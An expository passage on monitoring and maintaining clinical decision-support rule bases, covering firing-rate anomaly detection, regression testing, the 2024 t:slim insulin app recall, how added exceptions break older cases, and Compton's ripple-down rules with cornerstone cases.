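The hospital found the fault by chance in February 2013, when one of the researchers was demonstrating the reminder to colleagues and it did not fire for several test patients. Staff corrected the rule the next day.

Rerunning old patient records would not have revealed the problem, because those records still contained code 40. To catch such a problem, testers have to order the drug again through the current system, so that the test patient's record contains the current code.

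Programs can monitor the firing rates of hundreds of rules at once. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, evaluated six statistical methods, and *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* reports that all six identified the known malfunctions. But firing rates give little evidence of whether rules for rare emergencies work. A rule that fires once a year on average has a 61% chance of not firing for six months even when it works. A daily test with an artificial patient gives much better evidence for such a rule.

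### A procedure for monitoring and changing rules

A team that runs a rule base needs a routine for finding faults and another for making changes without adding new ones:

1. **Log every decision.** The log should record the readings, the rules that matched, the rule that fired, the action and the version of the rule base. It should include every case in which no rule fired. A weaning system produces hundreds of entries per patient per day, so a program has to summarize them.
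2. **Track firing rates.** The team should chart each rule separately, along with the share of cases in which no rule fires. An increase in unmatched cases can be the first sign of a new kind of patient.
3. **Review overrides and near misses.** One user overrode a blood-test reminder with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!", which exposed a rule that did not distinguish eye drops from the capsules given to transplant patients.
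4. **Announce outside changes in advance.** Whoever changes a drug code, a sensor or a pump should be able to look up which rules depend on it.
5. **Rerun stored cases after every change.** This is called regression testing, and it has to include rules that nobody meant to change. Someone other than the editor should check the results.
6. **Keep the last approved version ready.** The system should also record every edit automatically, so that nobody has to search backup tapes.

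Reviewing overrides can be quick, because a few rules often cause most of them. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. However, an override review covers only rules that fire, so it would not have found the missing lead tests.

Restoring the previous version helps only if a change to the rules or their software caused the problem. It would have ended the lead-test and upgrade faults in Boston, but not the amiodarone fault, because that rule had never changed.

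Regression tests of a system's decisions also miss faults elsewhere in the system. In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of an iPhone app for its t:slim X2 insulin pump, which can adjust insulin doses automatically. According to the FDA's recall notice, the app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra communication with the pump drained its battery. The pump could then shut down earlier than expected and stop delivering insulin. By mid-April, the company had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. Comparing only the pump's dosing decisions before and after the update would not have revealed the fault.

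Few organizations can afford every precaution. Circle Informatics' *best practices for preventing cds malfunctions* (2018) summarizes a study in which experts agreed on 47 practices. Some of these require a data warehouse, a large central store of hospital records. The experts also asked how hospitals and software vendors should share responsibility. A small hospital could start with automatic version records and a few artificial patients. These cost much less than a data warehouse and would have revealed the amiodarone fault if one of the artificial patients had newly started the drug.

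### How one exception breaks older cases

When an expert system makes a wrong decision, engineers usually add an exception, a habit that Parnas criticized. The earlier rule that raises the oxygen supply when blood oxygen is below 94% had no exception for severe chronic lung disease. Suppose an engineer adds this one: IF the patient has severe chronic lung disease, THEN leave the oxygen supply unchanged.

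The exception is right for a patient with the disease whose level is 90%, but wrong for one whose level is 82%, because that patient needs more oxygen. The engineer could narrow the exception to patients with a level of at least 88%.

| Patient | Original rule | First exception | Narrower exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, oxygen 90% | Raise | Raise | Raise |
| Severe chronic lung disease, oxygen 90% | Raise (wrong) | No change | No change |
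| Severe chronic lung disease, oxygen 82% | Raise | No change (wrong) | Raise |
| Severe chronic lung disease and carbon monoxide poisoning, reading 90% | Raise | No change (wrong) | No change (wrong) |

If the team has stored the first three cases, regression testing catches the error in the first exception and passes the narrower one. The fourth patient has a falsely high reading and needs extra oxygen. The original rule provided it, though for the wrong reason, but both exceptions withhold it. No test reveals this because nobody has stored such a case.

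### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and his colleagues dealt with this problem while maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system from the 1980s that interpreted thyroid tests for a clinical laboratory. When the system interpreted a case badly, they added the case to a database that they used to test later changes to the rules. They called the stored cases cornerstone cases.

This work led Compton and Bob Jansen to doubt that experts could state rules that hold in every case. They argued that when experts explain a conclusion, they justify it for the case at hand by pointing to features that distinguish it from other cases they have in mind. The same explanation may fail for a different patient.

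Their solution, ripple-down rules, keeps each correction together with the case that prompted it. Nobody edits an existing rule. The oxygen example would develop as follows:

1. A patient with pneumonia and an oxygen level of 90% prompts the first rule, which raises the oxygen supply when the level is below 94%. The system stores this patient as the rule's cornerstone case.
2. A patient with severe chronic lung disease and the same level receives the wrong advice. The system shows the expert both cases, and the expert chooses a difference between them, the lung disease.
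3. This difference becomes the condition of an exception attached to the first rule. The engine checks the exception only when the first rule has matched.
4. A patient with the same disease and a level of 82% later receives the wrong advice from the exception. The expert attaches a further exception, which raises the oxygen supply if the level is below 88%.

This structure prevents some of the errors that ordinary maintenance introduces. A new exception cannot affect patients who never reach the rule above it. If the exception would also match a stored case that the rule handled correctly, the expert has to add a condition that distinguishes the new case from the stored one. The tree also fixes the order of the rules, whereas in NASA's thruster program the outcome depended on their position in a file.

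Compton, Tri Cao and Julian Kerr go further in a paper in *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2004). They propose that editing rules has no advantage over adding corrections and risks introducing new errors. This is hard to accept for a change like the amiodarone code. One edit to a shared list of codes would repair every rule that mentions the drug, whereas a team that only added corrections might have to wait for each rule to fail. Compton, Cao and Kerr are more convincing about the limits of stored cases. They consider such cases the only way to characterize what a rule base does, but acknowledge that "the testing is only as good as the cases available", which is the problem with the carbon monoxide patient.

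### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

Ripple-down rules depend on an expert to review the system's conclusions, because the rules are corrected only when someone notices an error. As the rules improve, the expert has to read more correct conclusions to find each wrong one.

In 1996, Compton and colleagues tested a program that could reduce this work. It kept a record of past cases and warned when a new case differed enough from earlier ones that had followed the same path through the rules. Richard Dazeley and Byeong-Ho Kang, in another paper from the 2004 workshop, report that on the Garvan data the program warned about roughly 92% of the errors. It flagged 17% of cases, although only 2.6% contained errors. In 10,000 cases, an expert would review 1,700 to find about 239 of the 260 errors, and the other 21 would pass without a warning.

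Dazeley and Kang used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to recognize unusual combinations of rules. It warned about 97.7% of the errors, and after 5,000 cases it was giving warnings for fewer than 8% of cases. The test used randomly generated data and a simulated expert who never made mistakes. The figures look better than the earlier ones, but Dazeley and Kang call the results preliminary and say a direct comparison is not yet possible.

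Both programs detect unfamiliar cases only from the data that reach the rules, so neither would give a warning if a patient's heart were failing but those readings looked ordinary. The neural network also learns from the expert's corrections, so an unnoticed error can train it to classify a dangerous combination as safe.

In a laboratory, a specialist can correct a wrong interpretation before a doctor acts on it, and the correction then protects later patients. A closed-loop system acts without this review. A team can find some failures earlier by running new rules on a simulator or in shadow mode. But if nobody has imagined or simulated a situation, the team can't correct the rules for it until it happens and someone recognizes that the system got it wrong.
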